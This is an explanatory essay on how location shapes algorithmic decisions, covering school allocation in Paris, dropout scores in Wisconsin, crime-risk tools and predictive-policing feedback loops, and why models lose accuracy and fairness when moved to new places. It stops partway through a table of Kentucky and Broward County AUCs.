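Paris families rank the public lycées they want, and a points system called Affelnet allocates the places. Location carries the most weight, followed by grades and then social criteria. Since a reform in 2021, pupils have had priority at five lycées, each less than 25 minutes from the collège (lower secondary school) for their sector. Each lycée has a quota for pupils on means-tested scholarships, and pupils from collèges with disadvantaged intakes receive a bonus of 400, 800 or 1,200 points in 2026.

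The bonus depends on the collège, so well-off pupils who attend a disadvantaged one also receive it. The Académie de Paris intends this to reward families who choose a socially mixed school, whereas a catchment rule gives the same families a reason to leave.

A French research institute reports that social and academic segregation between the city's public lycées fell by 30 to 40% in two years (IPP, 2023). The system placed 99.1% of pupils in the main round in 2025, up from 91.6% in 2020, and about 91% got one of their first three choices.

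Le Monde's *Affelnet* (2021) reported that many parents were sceptical before the first results. Café pédagogique, an education news site, later complained that the wealthiest districts had escaped the change. Two of the most prestigious lycées, Henri-IV and Louis-le-Grand, joined the system in 2022 under separate rules that let them preserve their academic standards. Segregation between public lycées would also fall if richer families left for private ones. The Académie de Paris reports a net flow of pupils from private collèges to public lycées in 2025, but it is assessing its own policy.

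### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools also use predictions to decide which of their pupils need help. From 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin's education department scored middle-school pupils on their chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts about each pupil and their surroundings. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 pupils with whether they graduated on time. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, and nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

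To find out whether the warnings helped, researchers compared pupils just on either side of the high-risk cutoff. The label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never told schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did, so a weak effect would not be surprising.

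The scores could also rank pupils in the wrong order. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white pupils had a score of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have started with the white pupils, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

Perdomo and colleagues then tested how much the individual data added. They trained one model on all the data, including test scores and attendance, and another on only school and district data, such as school size and local income. From a test group of about 40,000 pupils, each model picked the 11% it rated most at risk. Of the pupils the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school and district model picked.

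They argue that this difference hardly matters for targeting help. Each list contains about 4,400 pupils, so if tutoring raised every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, either list would produce 220 extra graduates. But this assumes that tutoring works equally well for everyone on both lists. The full model's list includes about 1,720 pupils who did not graduate on time, and the school-based list about 1,410. If tutoring helped the same share of these pupils on each list to graduate, the full model's list would produce 22% more extra graduates. The school-based list could also produce more, because its pupils had better attendance and test scores and might need less help to graduate.

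Targeting by school misses struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of the test group were not on the school-based list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But targeting by school avoids labelling individual children as likely failures, a practice former pupils criticised in The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

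It also suits remedies such as smaller classes and better buildings, which a school can't provide for one pupil at a time. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues caution that school and district data predict so well in Wisconsin because rich and poor pupils attend school in different districts, and that the result may not hold in a place like New York City.

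## Do crime-risk tools penalise people for where they live?

Courts and police, like schools, can make predictions about individuals or places. Judges, probation officers and parole boards use scores of a person's risk of reoffending when they decide on bail, sentences and release. Police forces use forecasts that score areas, and send patrols to those with the highest scores. A tool that scores people can penalise them for where they live because it asks about their neighbourhood, or because it predicts arrests, which depend on where the police look. People in the areas chosen by a forecast meet the police more often, and any arrests that follow go on their records and can raise their personal scores later.

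### What the questionnaires ask

Ohio's prisons department has chosen the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS) as the single tool for the state's courts and probation departments, according to the Ohio Administrative Code's *Ohio risk assessment system*. ORAS has several questionnaires for different stages of a case, and the one for people on probation or parole has a section on neighbourhood problems. Indiana adopted a version of ORAS, and the scoring guide in the Judicial Conference of Indiana's *Indiana Risk Assessment System* (2010) adds 1 point for living in a high-crime area and 2 for living where drugs are easily available, out of a maximum of 49. Having no stable home, or changing address three or more times in a year, adds another point.

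Three points can change a person's risk category. A man with 12 points from other items counts as low risk if he lives in a quiet area, but living in a bad area raises his score to 15, which makes him moderate risk. In the guide's figures, 9% of low-risk men and 34% of moderate-risk men failed on supervision. Those are averages for whole categories, so the difference between a man with 12 points and one with 15 is smaller. But an official who sees only the category may treat the two very differently.

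The guide lists "the police frequent the area" as one sign of a high-crime area, so an assessor can add a point because of where commanders send their patrols. People's own answers can also raise their scores. Someone who says that drugs are easy to buy nearby gets points for it, even if they don't use drugs.

The pretrial questionnaire has no question about the defendant's neighbourhood, but it adds 1 of its 9 points if the defendant has not lived at the same address for six months. That point is enough to move someone who otherwise has 2 points from low to moderate risk.

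COMPAS, the tool in the Wisconsin case, is harder to assess because its formula is secret. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile* lists 137 items, some of them about the person's living situation. Livingston County, New York, printed a questionnaire from the developer's software in 2024. This document, *Interview Questions*, includes questions about whether there is much crime where the person lives, whether there are gangs, whether neighbours feel the need to carry weapons, how often the person has moved and how long they have lived at their current address. The answers may not all count towards the main reoffending score. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) reports that the developer has named criminal history, criminal friends, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency as that score's main inputs.

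Questions about friends can reintroduce the effect of neighbourhood. The Livingston County form asks how many of the person's friends have ever been arrested, which depends partly on how heavily the police patrol where those friends live. Karp (2023) argues in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?* that scoring people on their associates and relatives is empirically unsound and raises constitutional problems.

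Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) lists its 43 inputs, which include the distance between the prisoner's home and the prison but nothing on local crime. RisCanvi classes distance as a dynamic factor, a type that should in principle improve as a prisoner makes progress. This classification fits distance poorly, because a prisoner can make progress without the distance changing.

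Some developers leave location out of their tools. The designers of one tool, described in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021), excluded zip codes because they worried about bias. They noted that anyone who knew an offender's zip code could usually be quite sure of the offender's race.

### Does neighbourhood information improve the scores?

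To build the ORAS probation questionnaire, Latessa, Lemke and colleagues collected about 200 possible risk factors on 678 people and followed them for roughly a year, as described in *The Creation and Validation of the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS)*. They kept the factors associated with new arrests and gave most of them one point each. This method doesn't adjust for overlap between factors. If people in high-crime areas also tend to have longer criminal records, the neighbourhood item may have been kept because it repeats what the record already shows.

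Jabri tested whether neighbourhood data improve predictions of reoffending, using the COMPAS scores and addresses of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 to 2016. Adding census-tract data changed the share of correct predictions by between −0.03 and 0.04 percentage points. But tract data accounted for 19 to 24% of the gap between Black and white defendants' COMPAS scores, and for 9 to 19% of the gap between defendants with a public defender and those without. In Jabri's own models, adding tract data increased overprediction for Black and poor defendants and reduced it for others.

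This doesn't prove that COMPAS penalises defendants for their addresses, because Jabri could not see their answers to the questionnaire, and the tract may stand in for one of those answers, such as whether their friends have been arrested. The finding about accuracy is more useful to a court choosing a tool, because it suggests that the court could drop neighbourhood data with almost no loss of accuracy.

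### Arrests are not the same as offences

Latessa and colleagues counted a new arrest as reoffending. They wanted to identify people who were a danger to the community, and convictions would have taken longer than their one-year follow-up. But an arrest requires both an offence and a police officer who finds out about it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites evidence that the chance of being caught varies by place. Because police in Seattle concentrated on certain areas, they were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did the same. Another study used mobile phone data to measure how fast people drove, and found that police issued more speeding tickets in some neighbourhoods than the driving there could explain.

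Suppose two areas each contain 1,000 people whom a court has released. In each area, half have an 80% chance of offending in any year and the other half have a 20% chance, so 500 people offend in each area every year. The police arrest 20% of offenders in the first area and 40% in the second, where they have twice as many patrols. For simplicity, assume that an arrest doesn't change anyone's behaviour or put them in prison.

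| | Lightly policed area | Heavily policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Offend in year 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Arrested in year 1 | 100 | 200 |
| ...chance of offending in year 2 | 68% | 68% |
| ...chance of arrest in year 2 | 13.6% | 27.2% |
| Not arrested in year 1 | 900 | 800 |
| ...chance of offending in year 2 | 48% | 45.5% |
| ...chance of arrest in year 2 | 9.6% | 18.2% |

A model that predicts arrest from a person's area and past arrests would output the four arrest percentages in the table as its scores. These scores would be perfectly calibrated as predictions of arrest. But someone with a clean record in the heavily policed area would score higher (18.2%) than someone with an arrest in the other area (13.6%), although the second person is much more likely to offend. If judges detained everyone with a score above 15%, they would detain everybody from the heavily policed area and nobody from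 the other.

Without the area, the model scores everyone with a past arrest at 22.7% and everyone without one at 13.6%, which is the correct order. Including the area made the scores better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime, partly because a clean record is slightly better evidence of good behaviour where more police are watching. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that, in models where an input has a linear effect, developers should leave it out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse.

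The researchers also tried this on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows how many crimes these people went on to commit, so the researchers simulated those crimes. Which model was better depended on how strongly they assumed the neighbourhood influenced crime, and the arrest data alone cannot show how strong that influence is.

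Removing the area from a tool's inputs doesn't remove the effect of policing. In the example, a judge who detains everyone with a past arrest will detain 200 people from the heavily policed area and 100 from the other, although people in the two areas offend equally. This matters in a dispute over a tool that US federal probation officers use, which gives Black people higher scores on average. One study attributed 66% of the difference to criminal history and concluded that bias was unlikely. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) objects that criminal history is not a neutral explanation, because it affects the relationship between race and future arrest.

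The same article describes a list of people whom Chicago's police expected to be involved in gun violence, as victims or perpetrators. Officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects. The list predicted who would be arrested, not who would be involved in shootings.

Catalonia uses a stricter outcome, counting people as reoffenders only if they return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years. Singh and Castillo prefer this to arrests because a court has examined the evidence, and because arrest rates often differ between groups. But courts can convict only people the police have caught. If courts convicted the same share of arrested people in both areas of the example, the heavily policed area would still have twice as many convictions.

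The problem is probably worst for offences with no victim to report them, such as drug offences. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers on the scene about 6%. Extra patrols should therefore affect the number of recorded burglaries less than the number of recorded drug offences, though they may still affect how many burglars the police catch.

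### How patrol forecasts can feed on themselves

An area forecast can also influence the data it later learns from. In PredPol, which Los Angeles and other US cities used in the 2010s, each recorded incident temporarily raises the forecast for the same area. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used it to look for drug crime. They used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. In the simulation, the program kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

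In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use an urn of coloured balls to explain how these loops arise. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in one area, and each black ball a recorded crime in another. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send their only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. The area with more balls gets more visits, so the police have more chances to add to its total.

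If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn model does not reliably lead to equal visits. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the red area's long-run share of visits is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Starting with more balls makes extreme results less likely, but then the outcome depends on the old records.

Unequal crime rates make the result worse. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area's share of visits tends towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give the second area 52%. They ran a similar simulation for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on their estimates of drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

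These results assume that the police learn about crime only by finding it. Residents also report crimes, and they can do so on days when no officer visits. When Ensign and colleagues gave both sources equal weight, the forecasts were still wrong, but by less. In the 10% and 11% example, their formula puts the second area's share at 53.6%, compared with the correct 52.4%. In their simulations of PredPol, however, forecasts seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

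The type of crime therefore matters a great deal. A burglary forecast that relies mostly on victims' reports has a steady source of information from outside the police, whereas a drug forecast relies largely on what officers find. The models also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, officers should find less of it in the areas they visit most, which would weaken the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated patrols in Baltimore, acknowledges the same omission and adds that the direction of the bias between neighbourhoods could reverse over a longer period.

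Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction that does not require access to the forecasting program's code. If the police spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in the other, they would discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second before updating the forecast, which cancels out the difference in patrols. In the simulations, the corrected forecasts moved close to the true pattern but remained noisy.

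### When residents don't report crime

The correction may fail if residents of some areas report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. A forecast based only on those reports, with no incidents added by officers, would send two-thirds of patrols to the first district. The second district would get too little protection, a different harm from the excessive policing in the Oakland simulation.

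*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* cites research on Kensington, where the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime at all. Whether a crime is recorded therefore depends on decisions by both the victim and the police, and the final data rarely show whose decision kept a crime out.

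These problems can also arise outside the United States. Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018), in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*, built a forecast for Bogotá in which, as in PredPol, one crime raises the expected number of others. If people in some districts report less of the crime that occurs there, a forecast trained on those reports will underestimate those districts' need for patrols.

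This is difficult to detect because nobody has a complete count of crimes. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of areas with similar crime patterns. Auditors can use unusual results to decide where to look, but according to the paper, these results do not measure how much crime is missing or show what caused the difference.

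### Parolees displaced by Hurricane Katrina

The examples so far have assumed that a neighbourhood affects arrests but not behaviour. If it also affects behaviour, a question about the neighbourhood could measure a real risk. Comparing parolees who move with those who return home is not enough to show whether it does, because people who choose to move may be more determined to change their lives.

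Hurricane Katrina forced some people to move. Before the storm in 2005, about half of the prisoners from New Orleans went back to their old surroundings on release. Afterwards, only one in five returned to the city, according to Pacific Standard's *Start Sending Parolees to New Neighborhoods*. Kirk's *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism* used property damage to isolate the moves that the hurricane caused. Parolees who moved to a different parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county, were substantially less likely to return to prison over the next three years. A university press release, *Moving away lowers re-incarceration risk for parolees* (2009), put the reduction in the first year at 15%.

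This is good evidence that where people live after prison affects whether they return to prison. But besides displacing people, Katrina disrupted housing, jobs and public services in New Orleans, which may have affected parolees who went back to the city. A return to prison, like an arrest, also depends partly on the authorities. Parolees who move to a new parish may be less likely to return to prison because they live far from old friends, or because the local police don't know who they are.

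Kirk's later work suggests that a concentration of former prisoners in an area also increases reoffending. According to Pacific Standard, adding 200 parolees to a community of 200,000 people would raise a one-year reoffending rate of 20% to 22.2%.

The Katrina result can be reconciled with the finding that neighbourhood data barely improve predictions. Kirk compared going home with starting somewhere new, while the questionnaires measure how much crime there is in the area. A person could break with old habits by moving from one high-crime area to another and still get the same score on the neighbourhood items. A person's criminal record may also already reflect the effects of the old neighbourhood.

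The items on stable housing may even count against someone who moves. A parolee who left New Orleans to get away from old friends and was arrested in Indiana four months later would receive a point on the pretrial tool for not having lived at the same address for six months. Frequent moves may well predict missed court dates, but the item doesn't distinguish someone who keeps losing their housing from someone who has left a bad situation.

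If the neighbourhood does raise a person's risk, it matters what officials do with that information. A parole officer who learns that a client is going back to a street full of former associates could help find a flat elsewhere. ORAS's designers had such uses in mind, since they wanted the tool to identify needs that treatment could address as well as to rank people by risk. A judge who uses the same points to justify detention takes away the defendant's freedom for a risk that comes partly from the place. The need to protect future victims is a reasonable argument for detaining someone who is dangerous now, whatever the cause, but it is weaker if the state could reduce the danger by paying for a few months' rent in another town.

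### Kentucky's counties

Even a tool that doesn't ask about location can affect people differently depending on where they live, because judges decide how to use its scores. Kentucky introduced its own pretrial tool in 2006 and replaced it in 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment, which several other states also use. Stevenson (2018) found that the gap between white and Black defendants' chances of release appeared to grow after judges began using the scores.

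*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports that release increased more for white defendants than for Black defendants statewide, but by similar amounts for both groups within the same county. Judges did not seem to be favouring white defendants within their own courts, but they applied the scores differently from county to county.

The invented lender produced a racial gap in the same way, by approving both groups at the same rate within each area but approving more people in one area than in the other. An audit of any one county would find nothing wrong.

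Wang and colleagues suggest that using the scores uniformly across the state might have made the results fairer and reduced incarceration. Some judges might object that their county has fewer services for supervising people after release. Another problem is statistical, because a statewide rule treats defendants alike only if a given score means the same level of risk in every county. Wang and colleagues found that prediction models tend to do worse when courts use them outside the place where they were trained.

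## Why does a model trained in one place do worse in another?

A predictive model reflects how inputs and outcomes went together in its training data, so it can go wrong in a place where they go together differently. Write X for the inputs, such as a person's income or past arrests, and Y for the outcome, such as a default or a missed court date. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two in one place. We can factor it in two ways:

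P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) describes the mix of people, and P(Y) is the base rate. The model estimates P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome for someone with given inputs. P(X|Y) describes the inputs of people who had a given outcome.

In covariate shift, P(X) differs between two places while P(Y|X) is the same. In label shift, P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) is the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself differs. Places can differ in several of these ways at once. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out that nobody can measure the true size of each shift from a finite sample.

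### A different mix of people

Suppose 60% of a lender's applicants in one town have steady jobs and 40% have irregular work, and that 90% of the first group and 60% of the second repay their loans. In a second town, each group repays at the same rate, but only 30% of applicants have steady jobs. This is called covariate shift, because the mix of applicants changes while the repayment rate for each group stays the same. A model trained in the first town still gives every applicant in the second the right probability of repaying, but if the lender approves everyone, its default rate rises from 22% to 31%.

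The new mix of applicants can also change the lender's approval rate. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) at J.P. Morgan address this problem in *SHAPSHIFT*. In one test, a model of California house prices predicted $60,400 more on average in high-income areas than in low-income ones. They attributed over half of the difference to the number and type of rooms.

In practice the estimates often get worse too. If only 20 of the 10,000 borrowers in the training data are farmers, the model has learned little about farmers. That hardly affects its results in a city, but it could make them much worse in a farming county. If the training data contain no farmers at all, we can't test whether farmers with the same inputs behave differently in the two places. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where two populations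 don't overlap.

### A different base rate

Suppose 40% of defendants in one county miss their court date, and a model trained there gives a particular defendant a 50% chance of missing court. A court in another county, where only 20% miss court, starts using the model. If this is pure label shift, the mix of inputs among people who miss court is the same in both counties, and so is the mix among people who attend.

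The right figure for the second county can be calculated using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the first county, the average defendant's odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A 50% score means odds of 1, so the defendant's inputs have multiplied the odds by 1.5, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Under label shift, this ratio is the same in the second county, where the average defendant's odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The defendant who scored 50% in the first county therefore has odds of 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 in the second, a probability of about 27%.

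| Model's score | Correct figure in the second county |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 73% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% |

Every score above 0% and below 100% is too high, but the order of the scores is unchanged. The AUC is also unchanged, because it measures the chance that someone who misses court scores higher than someone who attends, and this doesn't depend on how common each group is.

The harm comes from using the same threshold in both counties. Suppose judges detain everyone who scores at least 50%, and that this includes 70% of the people who would miss court and 30% of those who would attend. Among 1,000 defendants in the first county, they detain 460, of whom 61% would have missed court. Among 1,000 in the second, they detain 380, of whom only 37% would have missed court. To detain only people with a true risk of at least 50% in the second county, the judges would have to raise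 the threshold to 73%.

A court that knows both base rates can use this arithmetic to correct the scores. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) derive the same correction separately for each demographic group, since one group's base rate may change more than another's. They consider the assumption most plausible when people's underlying risk has changed but the way their inputs relate to the outcome has not.

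Base rates can differ between places without label shift. In the lending example, the repayment rate was 78% in the first town and 69% in the second, although every estimate was still right. A lender that mistook this for label shift and corrected for it would lower its estimate for people with irregular work from 60% to 48%, and might then refuse people whose chance of repaying had not changed.

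### A different relationship between inputs and outcomes

US states differ in whether a mortgage lender has recourse, meaning the right to pursue a borrower's other assets when selling the home doesn't cover the debt. *Recourse and Residential Mortgage Default* (Ghent and Kudlyak, 2011) found that recourse made default less sensitive to whether borrowers owed more than their home was worth. When the incentive to default was at the average for loans that had defaulted, borrowers were 30% more likely to default in states without recourse. For homes appraised at $500,000 to $750,000, they were twice as likely to default in those states.

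Recourse law can change which borrowers are riskier. One borrower might have a secure job but owe more than her house is worth, while another has plenty of equity but an unsteady income. Their chances of default might be 12% and 8% without recourse, but 5% and 8% with it. A model trained in a state without recourse would then rank them in the wrong order in a state with it. Adjusting for the base rate wouldn't fix the ranking, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

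*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an extreme case in which every probability p becomes 1 − p. If the mix of people stayed the same, a model with an AUC of 0.80 where it was trained would have an AUC of 0.20 in the new place, which is worse than guessing.

Concept shift often arises because the model is missing an input. Suppose defendants with a car miss court 10% of the time and those without one 30% of the time, in every county, but the tool doesn't use car ownership as an input. Among defendants with identical inputs, 80% have a car in one county and 30% in another. Their risk of missing court is therefore 14% in the first county and 24% in the second. If car ownership were an input, the concept shift would become covariate shift, and the same estimates would be accurate in both counties.

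*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 172 pairs of populations from eight datasets, including comparisons between US states. The most common kind of shift was a change in P(Y|X), how outcomes depend on the features, although machine learning researchers have concentrated on changes in P(X), how the features are distributed. The paper attributes much of the problem to missing variables. More records from the original place would not solve it, because they would lack the same variables.

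### Different records and definitions

P(Y|X) can also differ because institutions record different things under the same name. Ghent and Kudlyak found that in states where lenders could pursue borrowers for the remaining debt, defaults were more likely to end in a procedure that suits the lender. One example is a deed in lieu, in which the borrower hands over the house without a foreclosure. A developer who counted only foreclosures as defaults would miss more defaults in those states, and a model trained there would underestimate risk elsewhere.

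Crime-risk tools also differ in what they predict. Ohio's tool predicts arrests and Catalonia's predicts returns to prison, so a 30% risk would mean different things in the two systems. Inputs can differ too. If one state seals juvenile records and another doesn't, "no previous arrests" describes a different group of people in each. Even everyday categories vary by region. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses American names for soft drinks as its example of concept shift.

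Local outcome data may not reveal that the outcome is defined differently in the new place. If local police arrest people for minor offences that other forces ignore, an imported model tested against local arrests may appear to underestimate crime when it only underestimates arrests.

### How fairness can fail while accuracy holds

Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default, both in group X and in the rest of the population. Its decisions are right 80% of the time, whatever share of applicants would repay. In the place where the lender developed the model, half of each group would repay, so the model approves 50% of each group and satisfies statistical parity.

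| | Original place, both groups | New place, group X | New place, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Approved | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| Approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Repay among those approved | 80% | 73% | 83% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy and equal opportunity are unchanged in the new place, but a 9-point gap has appeared between the two groups' approval rates. Approved applicants in the two groups are also no longer equally likely to repay.

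Asiaee and Aryan prove that equal opportunity always holds when the groups' base rates change but P(X|Y), the distribution of features given the outcome, stays the same within each group. Statistical parity holds only if the changes in base rates happen to cancel out, or if the model's decisions are unrelated to the outcome. In their simulation, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 percentage points while the gap in approval rates grew from near zero to over 20. They built their test data to keep P(X|Y) the same within each group, so the result matches the proof but doesn't show that P(X|Y) stays the same between real places. If police watch one group more closely in the new place, its members' arrest records will change, and equal opportunity may fail too.

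Group composition matters even when each group's base rate stays the same. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* gives the example of a model that approves 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group makes up a share s of the population, the overall approval rate is 80% − 40% × s. In a city where every district is half and half, the approval rate is 60% everywhere. In a segregated city with the same overall population, the rate is 72% in a district where the second group makes up 20% of residents and 48% in one where it makes up 80%. The model is equally accurate in both cities and the gap between the groups is the same, but the segregated city has a 24-point gap between these districts. An auditor who tested the model for spatial fairness in the first city would have found nothing wrong.

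In simulations by Jafta and colleagues, audit thresholds borrowed from another population became relatively less reliable as samples grew, so collecting more data doesn't fix the problem.

### A limit on how much unfairness can grow

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, ask how large the gap between groups could become when a decision rule h moves from its original place S to a new place T. Δ(h, S) is the gap that h produces in S. For each group g, an analyst chooses a measure of how much the group's inputs and outcomes differ between S and T, and sets an upper limit B_g on that difference.

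The main bound is the largest gap that the rule could produce in any place within those limits. In symbols, where the maximum is over every possible place T′ that respects all the limits B_g:

Δ(h, T) ≤ max Δ(h, T′)

This is hard to calculate directly. But if the gap can grow by at most L_g for each unit of shift in group g, then:

Δ(h, T) ≤ Δ(h, S) + Σ L_g · B_g

The gap in the new place is at most the original gap plus an amount for each group. That amount is the largest possible shift for the group multiplied by the rule's sensitivity to that shift.

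For statistical parity between two groups under label shift, B_g is the largest possible change in the group's base rate. The sensitivity is |t_g − f_g|, the difference between the approval rates of people who would repay and people who would default. In the table above, that difference is 0.6 for both groups. If group X's base rate can change by 10 points and everyone else's by 5, the bound is 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 9 points, which equals the gap in the table. The actual gap reaches the bound because the base rates moved in opposite directions. If both had fallen, the gap would have been 3 points. Accuracy therefore has a drawback, since a rule that separates people who would repay from people who would default more sharply is also more sensitive to changes in base rates.

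Under covariate shift, the extra term for each group is √(β_g(1 − β_g) · V_g), where β_g is the group's approval rate in the original place. V_g is the variance of the ratio of each type's share of the group in the new place to its share in the old, and it measures how unevenly the mix of people has changed. Suppose the lender approves half of each group, and half of each group belongs to types that become 1.5 times as common while the other half belongs to types that become half as common. V_g is then 0.25 for each group, and the bound allows the gap to grow by 50 points. The gap could grow that much only if the lender approved exactly the types that became more common in one group and those that became rarer in the other.

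All these bounds assume that the institution keeps the same rule and that the limits B_g are correct. The institution can't know whether the limits are correct without some information about the new place. The simple formulas also require pure label shift or pure covariate shift, and Chen and colleagues say that they can't be combined to cover a mixture of the two without further information. Their measure of unfairness ignores the size of each group, so a bound on the gap between racial groups would not limit the gap between districts in the segregated city.

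They tested the bounds on 1.6 million US census survey records, using models that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 and comparing men with women. For models moved between states, the covariate-shift bound on statistical parity was useful only at some approval thresholds. They chose that bound because the inputs appeared to shift far more than the label. But the bound assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, and Wang, Liu and their co-authors present evidence that it often changes, so a lender should check the assumption for the places involved before relying on the bound.

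### Testing on places the model has not seen

Developers usually train a model on a random selection of records and test its predictions on the rest. In cross-validation, they divide the records into several parts, called folds, and test the model on each fold after training it on the others. With random folds, most test records have close neighbours in the training data. A model that predicted house prices by copying the price of the nearest house could do well on such a test without having learned anything about houses in another city.

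Ben-David (2026), in *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response*, shows the effect on a model that the US Census Bureau uses to find areas where few households return their forms. The study used 25 facts about each of 71,076 census tracts. After accounting for those facts, neighbouring tracts still had similar errors. Moran's I, which measures how closely neighbours resemble each other and is near zero when there is no pattern, was 0.399. The prediction error was about 3.9 percentage points with random folds and 5.0 when Ben-David held out whole regions. The model that best fitted the full dataset, after a penalty for complexity, was the weakest of the leading candidates in held-out regions.

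House price models have the same problem, which matters because lenders use automated valuations. Ahmed and Hawkins (2026), in *Residential Price Modeling using Spatially Validated Machine Learning Methods*, modelled prices in Toronto and in Islamabad and Rawalpindi, Pakistan. They grouped nearby homes into five folds and held out each fold in turn for testing. This showed that random folds had made the models look more accurate than they were.

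Testing a model on held-out regions can also make it look worse than it will be in use. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a global map of a leaf trait whose model explained 62% of the variation in a random test and 30% in a spatial one. Either figure could mislead, depending on where people use the map. In simulations of forest mapping in the Amazon, testing on random folds overstated performance when the training sites were clustered, and testing on held-out blocks understated it when the sites were spread evenly over the area.

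Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing cross-validation folds so that the distances between test and training points match the distances between the training points and the places where the model will be used. A lender that already operates in every county and plans to stay there can learn a lot from a random test split, because its future applicants will live near past ones. A lender that plans to enter a new state should hold out whole states and check both accuracy and approval gaps between groups in each one.

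A model's performance in one held-out region may still not predict its performance in another. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, trained models of commuting on one US state at a time and tested them on counties in the others, using data from 2,265 counties. Performance varied widely, and models may transfer well from one place to another but badly in the opposite direction. Testing on held-out regions also covers only the differences that exist within the data, so a lender that tests its model on every US state still won't know how borrowers would behave under another country's bankruptcy law.

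## How much accuracy and fairness is lost between places?

Researchers can measure how much accuracy and fairness is lost when a model is used in a new place by testing it and a local model on the same people. Wang and colleagues did this with the criminal records of 250,778 people in Kentucky and 1,954 in Broward County, Florida. Their models predicted whether a person would face a new charge within six months or two years. For each period, the researchers made separate predictions for charges of any kind and for violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour charges, which gave twelve prediction problems. They trained nine types of model in each place, using only inputs that both datasets contained, such as age and past arrests.

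The table shows AUCs for predicting the broadest outcome, a new charge of any kind within two years. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a points table adds up a few whole numbers.

| Type of model | Broward test, local model | Broward test, Kentucky model | Kentucky test, local model | Kentucky test, Broward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.664 |
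| Random forest | 0.657 | 0.619 | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| Single decision tree | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.626 |
| Points table | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |

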